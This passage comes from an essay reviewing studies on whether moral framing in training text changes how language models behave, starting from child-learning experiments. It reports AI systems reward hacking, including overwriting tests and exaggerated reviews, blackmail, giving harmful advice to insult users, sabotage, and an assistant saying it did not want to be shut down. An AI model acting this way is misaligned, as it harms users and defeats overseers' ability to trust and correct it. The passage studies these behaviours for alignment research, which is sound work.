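The experimenters then left each child with a doll. According to UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, the children who had seen the punishment imitated the attack less than either other group. When the experimenters then offered all the children stickers and juice for every act they could reproduce, the difference disappeared, so the children who had seen the punishment had learned as much as the others.

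Macmillan's psychology textbook compares this with Edward Tolman's work on latent learning, in which rats explored a maze without reward and showed what they had learned only once there was food at the end. According to Bandura, children can learn an act without reward, but the rewards they expect affect whether they perform it.

The adult who spanked the attacker also condemned him, so the experiment can't show whether the moral framing or the punishment deterred the children.

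The second test changed the incentive, but it also had an adult ask for the acts, which amounts to permission. So the test is good evidence of what the children had learned, but weaker evidence that they would have attacked the doll for gain on their own initiative. The narrator of the Bobo doll film defends using a doll by pointing out that one would test bombardiers on simulated targets, not on San Francisco. That argument is reasonable for a test of competence but works less well for a test of disposition, because a child who hits a toy may have no inclination to hit another child.

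Even so, the experiment supports the worry that an audience can learn a method from a story even if it punishes the character who uses it. That worry was behind the old film and comics codes.

### Moral stories and children's honesty

Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) tested whether stories about lying affect whether children lie, in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* They asked 268 Canadian children aged 3 to 7 to guess what toys were from the sounds they made. The experimenter put out a toy whose music gave no clue to what it was, told the child not to peek, and left the room for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that 198 of the children peeked.

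The experimenter came back, covered the toy and read the child a story. In "Pinocchio", the puppet's nose grows when he lies, and in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", a wolf eats the lying shepherd boy. In "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", George admits cutting down the tree and his father praises his honesty. A control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare". The experimenter then asked each child to tell the truth about whether they had peeked.

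Only the Washington story made a statistically significant difference. The odds of confessing were 3.13 times as high as in the control group, but the effect was smaller than that ratio suggests. Lee and colleagues put the fall in lying at about 18% and call it modest.

Lee and colleagues then changed the ending for another 60 children. In this version George lies, and his father finds out, takes away his axe and tells him how disappointed he is. The effect disappeared. They conclude that showing the benefits of honesty may work better than showing the negative consequences of lying.

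But the new ending changed what George did as well as what happened to him. The original George shows children who have done something wrong how to own up to it, while the new one shows them how to lie. To isolate the effect of the consequence, the researchers would have needed a version in which George confesses and is punished anyway. The instructions also differed between stories. Children who heard the original were told to be like George, while those who heard "Pinocchio" were told not to be like Pinocchio. Lee and colleagues describe the procedure for the altered story as otherwise identical, which may mean that children were told to be like George even though he lies in that version.

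Later work by one of the same researchers, summarised in McGill University's *Victoria Talwar, ECP, Publishes Paper in Developmental Psychology*, helps a little with this. Showing honesty and describing its good consequences each reduced lying among children aged 7 and 8, and combining the two reduced it among preschoolers.

### Do the results replicate?

*Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern using traditional Chinese stories. In one, a boy admits picking his uncle's flowers and the uncle praises him. In another, a father punishes a boy for falsely claiming to have found an easy way to peel walnuts. All 108 children had peeked. Thirteen of the 36 who heard about the honest boy confessed, compared with five of 36 who heard about the liar and three of 36 in the control group.

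Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, got comparable results with the Washington story among Chinese children aged 7 to 11. However, they counted children who had never peeked as honest, and the story came too late to affect whether children peeked.

*Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?* (Aydin, 2024) found the opposite in Turkey. The 176 children, aged 4 and 5, heard the stories before the temptation, and only "Pinocchio" significantly reduced lying. Aydin suggests that small children respond to a consequence they can picture, such as a growing nose. The timing may also matter, because a story told beforehand could stop a child from peeking, which would leave nothing to lie about. Aydin doesn't report how many children peeked.

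These are the percentages of children whom each team classed as honest:

| Study | Control | Story about a punished liar | Story about rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sai and colleagues | 8.3% | 13.9% | 36.1% |
| Liang and colleagues | 42.6% | 60% (altered Washington story) | 79.2% |
| Aydin | 37.8% | 71.7% ("Pinocchio"), 55.8% ("The Boy Who Cried Wolf") | 50% |

The rows aren't comparable with one another because the teams defined honesty differently. Within each row, children who heard about a punished liar were honest more often than the control group. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant, but the samples were small. The 17-point gap in Liang and colleagues' study is about as large as the effect Lee and colleagues reported for the original Washington story. So it would be a mistake to conclude that punishing the liar in the story has no effect.

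However, Sai and colleagues cite Romanian research in which neither kind of story increased confessions. National University of Singapore's *Can classic moral stories with anthropomorphized animal characters promote children's honesty?* (2025) reports that the Washington story had no effect on children aged 5 and 6, whether its hero was a boy, an elephant or a rat. Sai and colleagues attribute this to the comparison group, where many children confessed anyway.

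*An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty* (Ding, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 383 children and found that stories about rewarded honesty increased honesty only when an adult encouraged the children to be like the hero. Encouragement can't be the whole explanation, because the children in Sai and colleagues' experiment confessed more often even though they received no such encouragement. But the finding suggests that children don't always apply a story to themselves, even when they understand it.

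None of these experiments measured whether the stories taught children *how* to lie, which most of them could do already. Only Bandura's experiment directly supports the idea that punishment in a story can restrain an act without preventing people from learning it. Judging by the honesty studies, this restraint may be weak when the temptation is to cover something up. Sai and colleagues suspect that the children were afraid of getting into trouble if they confessed. A story in which a father punishes his son might even remind them of that risk.

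### Why a text predictor may be different

A child who sees a man get spanked for hitting a doll can expect to be spanked for doing the same. Bandura wrote in *Social Learning Theory* that seeing others punished can create inhibitions. But nothing happens to a model in pretraining when Rudd goes to prison. If he had got away in the story, the model would have done just as well by predicting that.

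A model might still behave as if it expected punishment, even without fearing it. If it learned that forgers usually get caught, it could avoid forgery because the plan was likely to fail. But this prudence would give it no reason to hold back when it was unlikely to be caught.

A model's viewpoint also differs from a child's. The film gave Bandura's children one obvious person to copy, and Lee's experimenter told children whom to be like. A model predicts the lines of Rudd, Mrs Tansley, the constables and the narrator, and the ending is bad only for Rudd. The training loss does not single out his prison sentence as the outcome that should matter to the model. Whether models still take on the habits of particular characters is a separate question.

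Learning and performance are also harder to separate in a base model. A child can learn an attack by watching it, without copying it, but a model learns the steps of a forgery by giving them a higher probability in contexts like the one where they appeared, which is already a tendency to produce them there. An arrest at the end of the story can restrain the model only by making forgery less likely in some of those contexts. A base model is therefore competent at a strategy if some prompt will bring it out, and disposed to use it if ordinary prompts do. A prompt that asks for the forgery outright is roughly equivalent to the offer of stickers and juice.

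Finally, the children in the honesty studies answered within minutes of hearing a single story, and Lee and colleagues note that they measured only its immediate effect. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous number of texts, in which some liars prosper and others don't. Putting the cherry-tree story in the model's prompt just before asking what it had done would be closer to the children's experience. That would test conditioning, and the model might go back to lying once the story was removed.

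## Experiments with warnings and moral commentary in training text

Researchers could test whether a judgement in training text restrains a model by training two copies on the same bad conduct, one with the judgement and one without, and comparing their behaviour afterwards. Few experiments come close to this design. The closest, which uses insecure code rather than swindles, had a discouraging result. Researchers who rewrote harmful web pages with moral explanations had better results, but they changed much more than the judgement.

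### Insecure code marked "do not use"

Programming tutorials often print bad code to show readers what to avoid. A common example builds a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, which lets an attacker insert commands. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on code with flaws like this one. One training set presented the insecure code as correct, while another added warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE" around it. Enkhbayar also tried prose about security flaws with no code, passing mentions of flaws in fiction and news, and examples of secure code. Clean code made up most of each training mixture.

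Enkhbayar then asked each model for ordinary features that a careless programmer might write insecurely, such as a login check.

| Training text | Outputs with insecure code | Count, if there were 30 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 16.7% | 5 |
| Insecure code, no warning | 83.3% | 25 |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 23 |
| Prose about flaws, no code | 33.3% | 10 |
| Mentions in fiction and news | 23.3% | 7 |
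| Secure code | 10.0% | 3 |

Every output from the model trained on warnings contained a warning, but only 76.7% had insecure code, so the model must have put warnings on some code without the flaws Enkhbayar was looking for. It seems to have learned the warning as part of how an answer looks. A person who copied the code would at least see "DO NOT USE" above it, but a computer that ran it automatically would ignore the comment. In the blackmail transcripts, the model similarly wrote that its action was wrong and still took it.

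Enkhbayar doesn't report the number of prompts, but it was probably 30, the smallest number that produces all six percentages. Sixty would also work, but only if all six counts were even, which is unlikely to happen by chance. One other figure doesn't fit 30. Enkhbayar found warning-style formatting in 12% of outputs from the model trained on prose, but three outputs in 30 would be 10% and four would be 13%.

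With 30 prompts per model, the warnings made a difference of two outputs, 23 against 25. Enkhbayar reports that this difference isn't statistically significant under Fisher's exact test. If the warnings had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 75% of the time.

The experiment doesn't show that the rates with and without warnings are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the warnings runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 14. If warnings cut the rate from 83% to 63%, an experiment of this size would more often than not find no statistically significant difference. Enkhbayar's conclusion that warnings provide "essentially no protection" is too strong, because they could have provided a moderate amount.

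The data show that the warnings did not come close to cancelling the effect of the code. The model trained on warnings wrote insecure code 60 percentage points more often than the original model, and the low end of the confidence interval is 40 points. The evidence about prose is much weaker. The number of outputs rose from five to ten, but chance would produce a gap that large nearly a quarter of the time.

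Enkhbayar looked for an explanation in a different model, Gemma-2-2B, using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into features. One feature associated with code execution had an activity of 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and less than 20 when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar concludes that the model does not distinguish describing a flaw from committing one. But a feature that tracks insecure code should respond to it whether or not it comes with a warning. Another feature may have tracked the warning but had too little influence on what the model wrote.

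The training loss is a simpler explanation. In these examples, insecure code came right after each warning, so the loss rewarded the model for producing that code and never for avoiding it.

The model could still write secure code. Telling it to be secure didn't help, but telling it that its training might be compromised cut the rate of insecure code to zero. Enkhbayar also got the rate to zero by holding selected features at zero during fine-tuning, but doing this only while the model was answering didn't have that effect.

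### Documents about whether Claude cheats

Developers often train models by scoring their answers. *Reward hacking* is when a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve, for example by overwriting the test that checks its program so that the test always passes. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reading about reward hacking would make a model more likely to do it. They continued training several pretrained models on one of two sets of invented documents, one in which Claude always exploits its reward when it can and one in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking about equally often, and neither demonstrated it.

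The researchers then gave the models tasks that somewhat encouraged cheating, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. A review that exaggerated the phone's features or played down its faults counted as reward hacking. The models could reason in a scratchpad and were told that nobody overseeing them would see it.

In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking was 4.7% at baseline, 9.1% after the "always" documents and 3.5% after the "never" documents. In a version of Claude Haiku, the corresponding rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Two other models showed only one of the two effects. The "always" documents didn't increase reward hacking in the second-largest model, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain, and the "never" documents didn't reduce it in the smallest, which had trouble staying on task.

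The "never" documents also had an unwelcome effect on the largest model, which reasoned about how to get a high reward in 0.5% of its answers before training on them and 2.2% afterwards, compared with 7.3% after the "always" documents. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the "never" documents explained that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. That explanation presents honesty as a way to get reward, which draws attention to the reward.

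These documents mostly describe conduct rather than judge it. A typical claim is that Claude "will NEVER reward hack". To isolate the effect of moral framing, the researchers would have needed two sets of documents in which Claude cheats equally often, but the writers condemn the cheating in only one set. They did show that a model can pick up a tendency from general claims about an AI that shares its name.

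Anthropic's usual kinds of later training removed the most harmful effects. Before that training, the Haiku model trained on the "always" documents tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on neither set. Afterwards, the rate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, except after one form of reinforcement learning, which left deceptive reasoning at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Some milder differences in reward hacking and in flattering users' political views remained, depending on the type of training.

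A small further experiment suggests that later training may have hidden some of the effect. The researchers took models whose reward-seeking reasoning had almost disappeared and trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. All began to cheat more, but those previously trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more than the others.

Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary. They used 92 to 150 million tokens of documents on a single subject and placed them all at the end of pretraining, so the claims were far more prominent than they would be in ordinary web text. Some grading criteria were also vague, such as whether a piece of writing used "overly complex or pretentious language".

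Newer experiments confirm that such documents can shape a model, but their results differ on how long the effects last. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents about their intended values. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found the effect easy to overturn. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about ship dispatchers who follow a charter of rules instead of maximising profit, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those decisions with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, but the model still endorsed the charter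 in conversation about as often.

Baines and colleagues also found that models learned a rule less well from documents that described dispatchers obeying it but gave no examples. This may help explain why the "never" documents in Anthropic's experiment, which also had no examples, had a modest effect.

### Harmful web pages rewritten with moral context

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added moral commentary to pretraining data. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and had a language model rewrite those scoring 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters, teachers' scripts or conversations between a parent and child. The rewritten text had to keep the original ideas, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and avoid teaching bad behaviour. Each sentence also had to be safe when read alone.

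In their example, the original is a bare catalogue entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that it shows people doing "very hurtful things" and that lynchings are a painful part of the country's history. Unlike the catalogue entry, the opening exchange condemns the lynchings, but it leaves out the city, the year and the souvenir trade.

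The rule about single sentences would change the story of Rudd considerably. "Rudd showed Mrs Tansley a letter from the bank, which he had typed himself that morning" might become "Rudd lied to Mrs Tansley with a forged letter, which was a crime and cost her £900." Splitting the text between sentences could then never separate the act from its condemnation. The rule would probably also require cutting the admirer's tip about the deliberate spelling mistake, since a forger could use it even if the next sentence condemned it.

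Maini and colleagues turned each page with a score of 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They then used these dialogues to produce articles, called moral education data, that explain the ethical principle without the request and refusal.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, adding one kind of text at a time. Every model then received ordinary training in answering questions and refusing harmful requests, after which they all seemed about equally safe. The differences emerged when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can wear away a model's habit of refusing. These are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded after the maths training:

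| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model less safe than training on raw text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) supports this with experiments on toxic language. Models pretrained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they also recognised it better, and later training reduced their toxic output more easily. This advantage could shrink if the training text was too toxic.

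Moral education had the smallest effect of the three additions, both in points and proportionally, although Maini and colleagues say it brought the largest gain. It reduced the success rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten pages. However, it was added last, and the order may matter. Moral education might have done more on its own, or the refusals might have done less if they had been added after it.

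The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from the moral commentary, because the rewriting removed harmful wording and turned messy web pages into tidy educational prose as well as adding judgements. The refusals closely resemble the behaviour the researchers tested, so they may have worked mostly as practice for the test. To isolate the commentary's effect, the researchers would have needed a version of the rewritten pages with the same details removed but no moral commentary.

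The safer models performed about as well as the others on general tests, averaging 42.9% against 42.8% for those trained on raw text. Their scores on the maths test and a trivia test were slightly lower. They did not refuse harmless requests that sounded harmful any more often.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a filter for invented documents about ChatGPT that rejects any document in which ChatGPT actually breaks its written principles, even if the writer calls this a failure. For example, it would reject a news story in which ChatGPT lied and everyone was appalled. A document may still describe a hypothetical violation or explain what ChatGPT should avoid.

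### Tags that mark harmful text

Developers can label a harmful passage instead of rewriting it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used an automatic classifier to score every sentence in a training set for toxicity, then put a tag meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. When they prompted the trained model with the "good" tag, its output had an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags. The models had only 124 million parameters.

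Maini and colleagues used a single tag, meaning roughly "potentially unsafe content", and inserted it at random points throughout harmful passages. They also changed how the model chooses its words:

1. The model considers several possible continuations at once.
2. For each one, it calculates how likely the harmfulness tag is to come next.
3. It discards the half where the tag is most likely and keeps the most probable of the rest.

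Combined with the rewritten pages and the other added text, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests after maths training to about 8%. When the researchers introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. That second model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten text, so the timing of the tags may not fully explain the difference.

A tag of this kind doesn't have to make the model averse to anything, because the word-choosing procedure uses it only as an alarm. The warnings in Enkhbayar's experiment might have worked the same way, but the model trained on them wrote "DO NOT USE" on everything, including some apparently harmless code, which would have made them a poor alarm. If the model had learned to write the warning only above insecure code, a developer could have filtered out any answer that began with it.

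Several members of the same team later studied when to introduce such text in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. For some models, the training data included the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the start. Others trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a final group trained only on safe pages throughout.

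The best time to introduce the new material depended on how text was sampled from the models. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the material was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After maths training, introducing it at about 20% worked best. With the procedure that avoids the tag, it was generally better to include the material from the beginning, although models that received it later were better at resisting prompts optimised to defeat them. Training only on safe pages again produced the least safe base models.

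Starting earlier also made it easier for a simple classifier to tell safe text from harmful text using the model's internal activity, especially with tags. But with ordinary sampling, the models with these clearer internal distinctions weren't the safest. A model can apparently get better at recognising harmful text without becoming correspondingly less likely to produce it.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models given the new material earlier also saw more of it, so timing and quantity changed together. They point out that more material didn't consistently make the models safer, which suggests that quantity isn't the whole explanation. They suspect that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than superficial rules about safety, but they didn't test this.

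### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| Study | Harmful material in the training text | Judgement | Stage | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkhbayar | Left intact | Warnings around the code | Fine-tuning | Insecure code in response to innocent requests |
| Hu and colleagues | Discussed but not demonstrated | Little, mostly claims about what Claude does | End of pretraining | Reward hacking and reasoning about reward |
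| Maini and colleagues | Rewritten or replaced with refusals | In or next to each sensitive sentence | Throughout pretraining | Compliance with harmful requests after maths training |

The most important difference is probably whether the harmful material stayed in the text. Enkhbayar's warnings surrounded complete, working examples of insecure code, while Maini and colleagues tried to remove anything that taught bad behaviour. Their rewritten pages are more like Enkhbayar's prose about security flaws, which led to insecure code in 33.3% of outputs instead of 76.7%. That prose also explained the dangers, so both experiments fit the idea that removing the method matters more than condemning it.

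The warnings were right beside the code, so distance between the act and the judgement can't explain Enkhbayar's result. A model may need an act and its condemnation to be in the same training sequence to connect them, but here that was not enough to stop the model from copying the act.

The stage of training may explain some of the difference. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can quickly teach a model what its answers should look like, which would explain why every output contained a warning. In pretraining, text about harm is one of many kinds of text, and later training determines which kinds the model imitates. Enkhbayar didn't train the models further as assistants. Doing so might have removed the warnings, the insecure code or both.

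The researchers also measured different things. Enkhbayar tested whether the model would write insecure code without being asked to. Maini and colleagues mostly tested whether a model would comply with harmful requests, which is weak evidence about whether it would deceive someone to complete a task of its own. Hu and colleagues came closest to testing that kind of deception, but their documents contained the least moral judgement.

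Tests of a model's opinion of some conduct can't fill that gap, as Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* when they tried the opposite kind of commentary. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 200 million tokens of documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own attempts.

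The researchers then trained the model on programming tasks where it learned to cheat. In earlier work, models that learned to cheat had also started to behave badly in unrelated situations, and the researchers hoped to prevent this by first teaching the model that cheating was acceptable. Instead, it behaved worse than a model that had learned to cheat without first being trained on the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Giving similar permission in the prompt during the programming tasks did prevent the wider misconduct.

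The documents failed even though such text can affect later learning. In a second experiment, documents linking reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning made models that learned to cheat adopt that style. Jose and Stastny suggest that it is easier to create a new association than to override one from pretraining, where models had presumably already learned to connect cheating with other bad conduct. If so, the models learned that connection from the way people write about cheating, and 200 million tokens of praise did not remove it. But the connection did not stop them from cheating, and once they had started, it seems to have made the rest of their behaviour worse.

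## What models take from characters in stories

A warning beside insecure code is written in one voice, but a story usually has several. A full version of the Rudd story would include Rudd, who schemes, Mrs Tansley, who trusts him, and the judge who sends him to prison. A model learns to predict all three, but the assistant that users talk to is a single character with fairly steady habits, so it matters which people in the training text those habits come from. If the assistant behaves more like the judge after training on such stories, the moral frame has probably helped, but if it behaves more like Rudd, including the judge may have made little difference.

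### A helper who takes revenge

*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned two models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, on short invented stories about people asking each other for help. In the first experiment, each model trained on sets of 6,000 stories about a help-seeker and a knowledgeable helper. In most stories, both people stay polite and the advice is good. In the others, the help-seeker suddenly starts cursing and insulting the helper, who keeps a friendly tone but begins giving subtly harmful advice.

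The researchers then tested the models in ordinary chat, on subjects the stories hadn't covered, such as insulin doses and a tripping circuit breaker. Another model played the user, who either stayed polite or turned abusive partway through. After training on a set with only 100 revenge stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with abusive users and in none with polite users. A version trained on no revenge stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with abusive users.

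In some of that 16%, the model may have taken the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice and given in, rather than taken revenge. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test with insults unrelated to the advice. In one scenario, a user mentions using supplemental oxygen while reading, later abuses the model for its dull writing, and asks whether to light the room with an LED candle or a wax one. After training on 2,000 revenge stories, GPT-4.1 recommended the dangerous option to abusive users in 8.4% to 64.4% of replies, depending on the scenario. After 100, it almost never did. Kimi-K2.6 did so in 3.2% to 21.5% of replies after 100 revenge stories, but in one scenario a version trained on none did so in 12.6%. The evidence that thousands of such stories can change an assistant is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a hundred can.

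The assistant acted like the schemer only when the other person had been rude, which was also the schemer's condition for acting that way. In fiction, the victims of admired rogues have often behaved badly too, and a model trained on those stories might learn a similar rule.

Nobody judges the helper in these stories. The researchers told the model that wrote the narration to keep it neutral, without commenting on the characters' actions or describing their thoughts. No version of the experiment had a narrator who condemned the sabotage or a plot that punished it, and no other experiment in *Story Imprinting* varied condemnation or punishment. The revenge stories resemble the barest account of Rudd's swindle, so they show that a model can adopt wrongdoing from stories that present it without moral framing. They don't show whether a sentence of blame, or a scene in which the helper loses a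 friend over the sabotage, would have made the assistant less vengeful.

### The character most like the assistant

The researchers next asked which characters influence the assistant most. They trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half about a polite, helpful character and half about a rival character of a different kind. Whenever someone told the helpful character not to do something, it started mentioning facts about bees. The rival did the same with crows. In a second set of stories, the researchers swapped the animals. An assistant would have no other reason to mention crows while planning a barbecue, so the animal it mentions shows which character the habit came from.

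When the rival was dismissive and unhelpful, the assistant adopted the helpful character's animal in about 50% of conversations and the rival's in about 10%. The gap was smallest when the rival was a polite person asking for help, with about 30% for the helpful character's animal and 20% for the rival's. A model can evidently pick up habits from the person asking for help too, though less readily than from the helper. Mrs Tansley's position in the swindle is closer to that person's than to the helper's.

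Another rival, a saboteur, sounded like an expert and confidently gave harmful advice. The assistant adopted the honest helper's animal more often than the saboteur's. However, the stories may have contained some disapproval. In the printed example, the saboteur tells a woman thinking of getting a second dog to shut it in a kitchen cabinet, and she grows more and more doubtful and finally walks away. Either the harmful advice or reactions like hers could have weakened the saboteur's influence.

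In a smaller experiment, with one training run per setting, the researchers paired the saboteur with the dismissive character. The assistant generally took more from the saboteur. This is a concern for stories like Rudd's, because a successful swindler has to be courteous, attentive and well informed, as a good assistant does, while an angry victim or a curt constable may resemble the assistant much less.

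The researchers explain these results by the similarity between the model's hidden states in stories and in later chats. When a character in a story hears "don't do that", the model's states reflect the conversation so far, including the character's behaviour. Training links those states to what the character does next. The more closely the model's states in a later chat resemble those from the story, the more likely the same behaviour becomes. This explanation fits another result, in which the assistant switched to the dismissive character's animal when a system prompt (standing instructions given before a chat) told it to be dismissive. The model had learned both habits, and the part it was playing determined which one appeared.

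Helpful and dismissive characters differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference makes a character influential. Another experiment changed only the name of the university on a character's mug, sweatshirt or diploma. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of characters linked to prestigious universities such as Yale and Cambridge in 49.6% of conversations, compared with 21.7% for characters linked to less prestigious ones.

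Opinions followed the same pattern. In another set of stories, characters argued about whether to give priority to future generations or to people alive today. GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 54.8% of its answers when the characters from elite universities did, in 21.1% when those characters took the other side, and in 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities at random. A character's university is no reason to agree with their opinion, so if resemblance works this way, a story can pass on a character's conduct for reasons unconnected with whether the conduct is right.

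Whether the character was human seemed to matter less. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs didn't influence the assistant significantly more than stories about people.

In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned models only on these stories, all of which were synthetic. When they mixed the stories into text more like ordinary pretraining data, a base model picked up the characters' habits much less. But *Story Imprinting* also cites some earlier evidence from real training text. Grosse and others (2023) estimated which pretraining documents had most influenced an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down, and one of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

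### Attitudes that nobody states

Much moral framing is implicit, so the hopeful argument would be stronger if models could learn an attitude that no one in a story states. The researchers tested this with stories about a helper who gives good advice on both spreadsheets and emotional troubles. Only the helper's manner shows a preference. In one story the helper's fingers pause mid-keystroke at the mention of a spreadsheet task, and in another they reach the keyboard almost before the request is finished. Two other models checked the narration, and the researchers discarded any story in which either found a stated preference.

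They then asked Kimi-K2.6 which of two tasks it would rather do. It chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after stories about helpers who seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, 16% after stories about helpers who seemed to dislike them, and 43% after neutral stories. The first group of models also chose logic puzzles over picking a comforting novel more often, though neither kind of task appeared in the stories.

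Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a study of therapy-style replies, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Another model wrote each set of about 340 reactions as if by someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as that they were incapable. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. The researchers then gave the models a clinician-written questionnaire that also asked about matters the training hadn't covered, such as why something had happened or what the person would do next. On those questions, the models chose the answer that matched the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, compared with about 17% before training.

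The beliefs also affected unrelated behaviour. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable said "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief when asked factual questions that both could answer.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn an evaluation from text that only implies it. But neither study tested whether a model learns that an act is wrong. The first dealt with preferences about office work, and the second with beliefs about a person's own worth. The attitude also belonged to the person whose behaviour the model was learning, whereas a narrator's contempt for Rudd is not Rudd's own attitude. If the narrator mentions that Rudd hummed while he typed the bank's letterhead, a model might learn from that detail to enjoy forgery, whatever the judge says later.

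Wu and colleagues did test what happens when the text puts some distance between the model and the reactions. With the same sentences, they measured how far one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, moved towards the trained belief on questions the training hadn't covered:

| How the training text presented the reactions | Shift towards the belief |
|---|---|
| As the model's own replies | 22.0 points |
| As another person's thoughts ("Sam thought…") | 16.5 points |
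| As entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 points |
| As examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 points |

Attributing the thoughts to Sam removed only a quarter of the effect, and turning them into worksheet examples removed about half. The formats also differed in ways other than distance, and none of them marked the thoughts as mistaken. Even so, the results suggest that attributing an attitude to someone else, as most novels do, does not stop a model from learning it.

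### AI characters who behave well

Kutasov and colleagues tried to use such effects to improve an assistant. They thought Claude had treated the blackmail test as a dramatic story, so they trained models on better stories about AIs. They generated the first set, 14 million tokens long, by prompting a base model to write fiction in which an AI embodied Claude's constitution. These stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but training on them significantly reduced misconduct in the tests.

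A later set of about 12,000 stories also narrated the AI's thoughts and feelings as it set boundaries, took criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to documents about the constitution cut blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. In the best combination of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the stories. The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories mattered, and they think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

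This material contained few schemers for anyone to condemn. The instructions ruled out examples of misconduct in documents that quoted Claude or another real model, in case Claude learned to see such behavior as its own. This precaution makes sense if a model tends to copy characters it identifies with. In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

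In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used transcripts of an assistant at work, rather than stories, to compare showing good conduct with giving reasons for it. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant passed up a chance to misbehave, in situations much like the tests. This reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new transcripts with extra instructions that led the assistant to reason about its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. After training on the best set, the rate was about 3%. The assistant avoided misconduct in both sets, so the difference probably came from the reasoning, though the instructions may have improved the answers in other ways.

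Another set of transcripts put the assistant in a position closer to the judge's. A *user* faced an ethical dilemma, typically one where breaking a norm would achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of transcripts in which the assistant itself resisted temptation. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

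This is the best evidence in these studies that learning to judge conduct can improve a model's own conduct. But the judgement came from the assistant, in its own voice, while it was doing its usual job. In most fiction, a narrator or a minor character does the judging, and the model may not connect either one with the assistant.

### AI characters who behave badly

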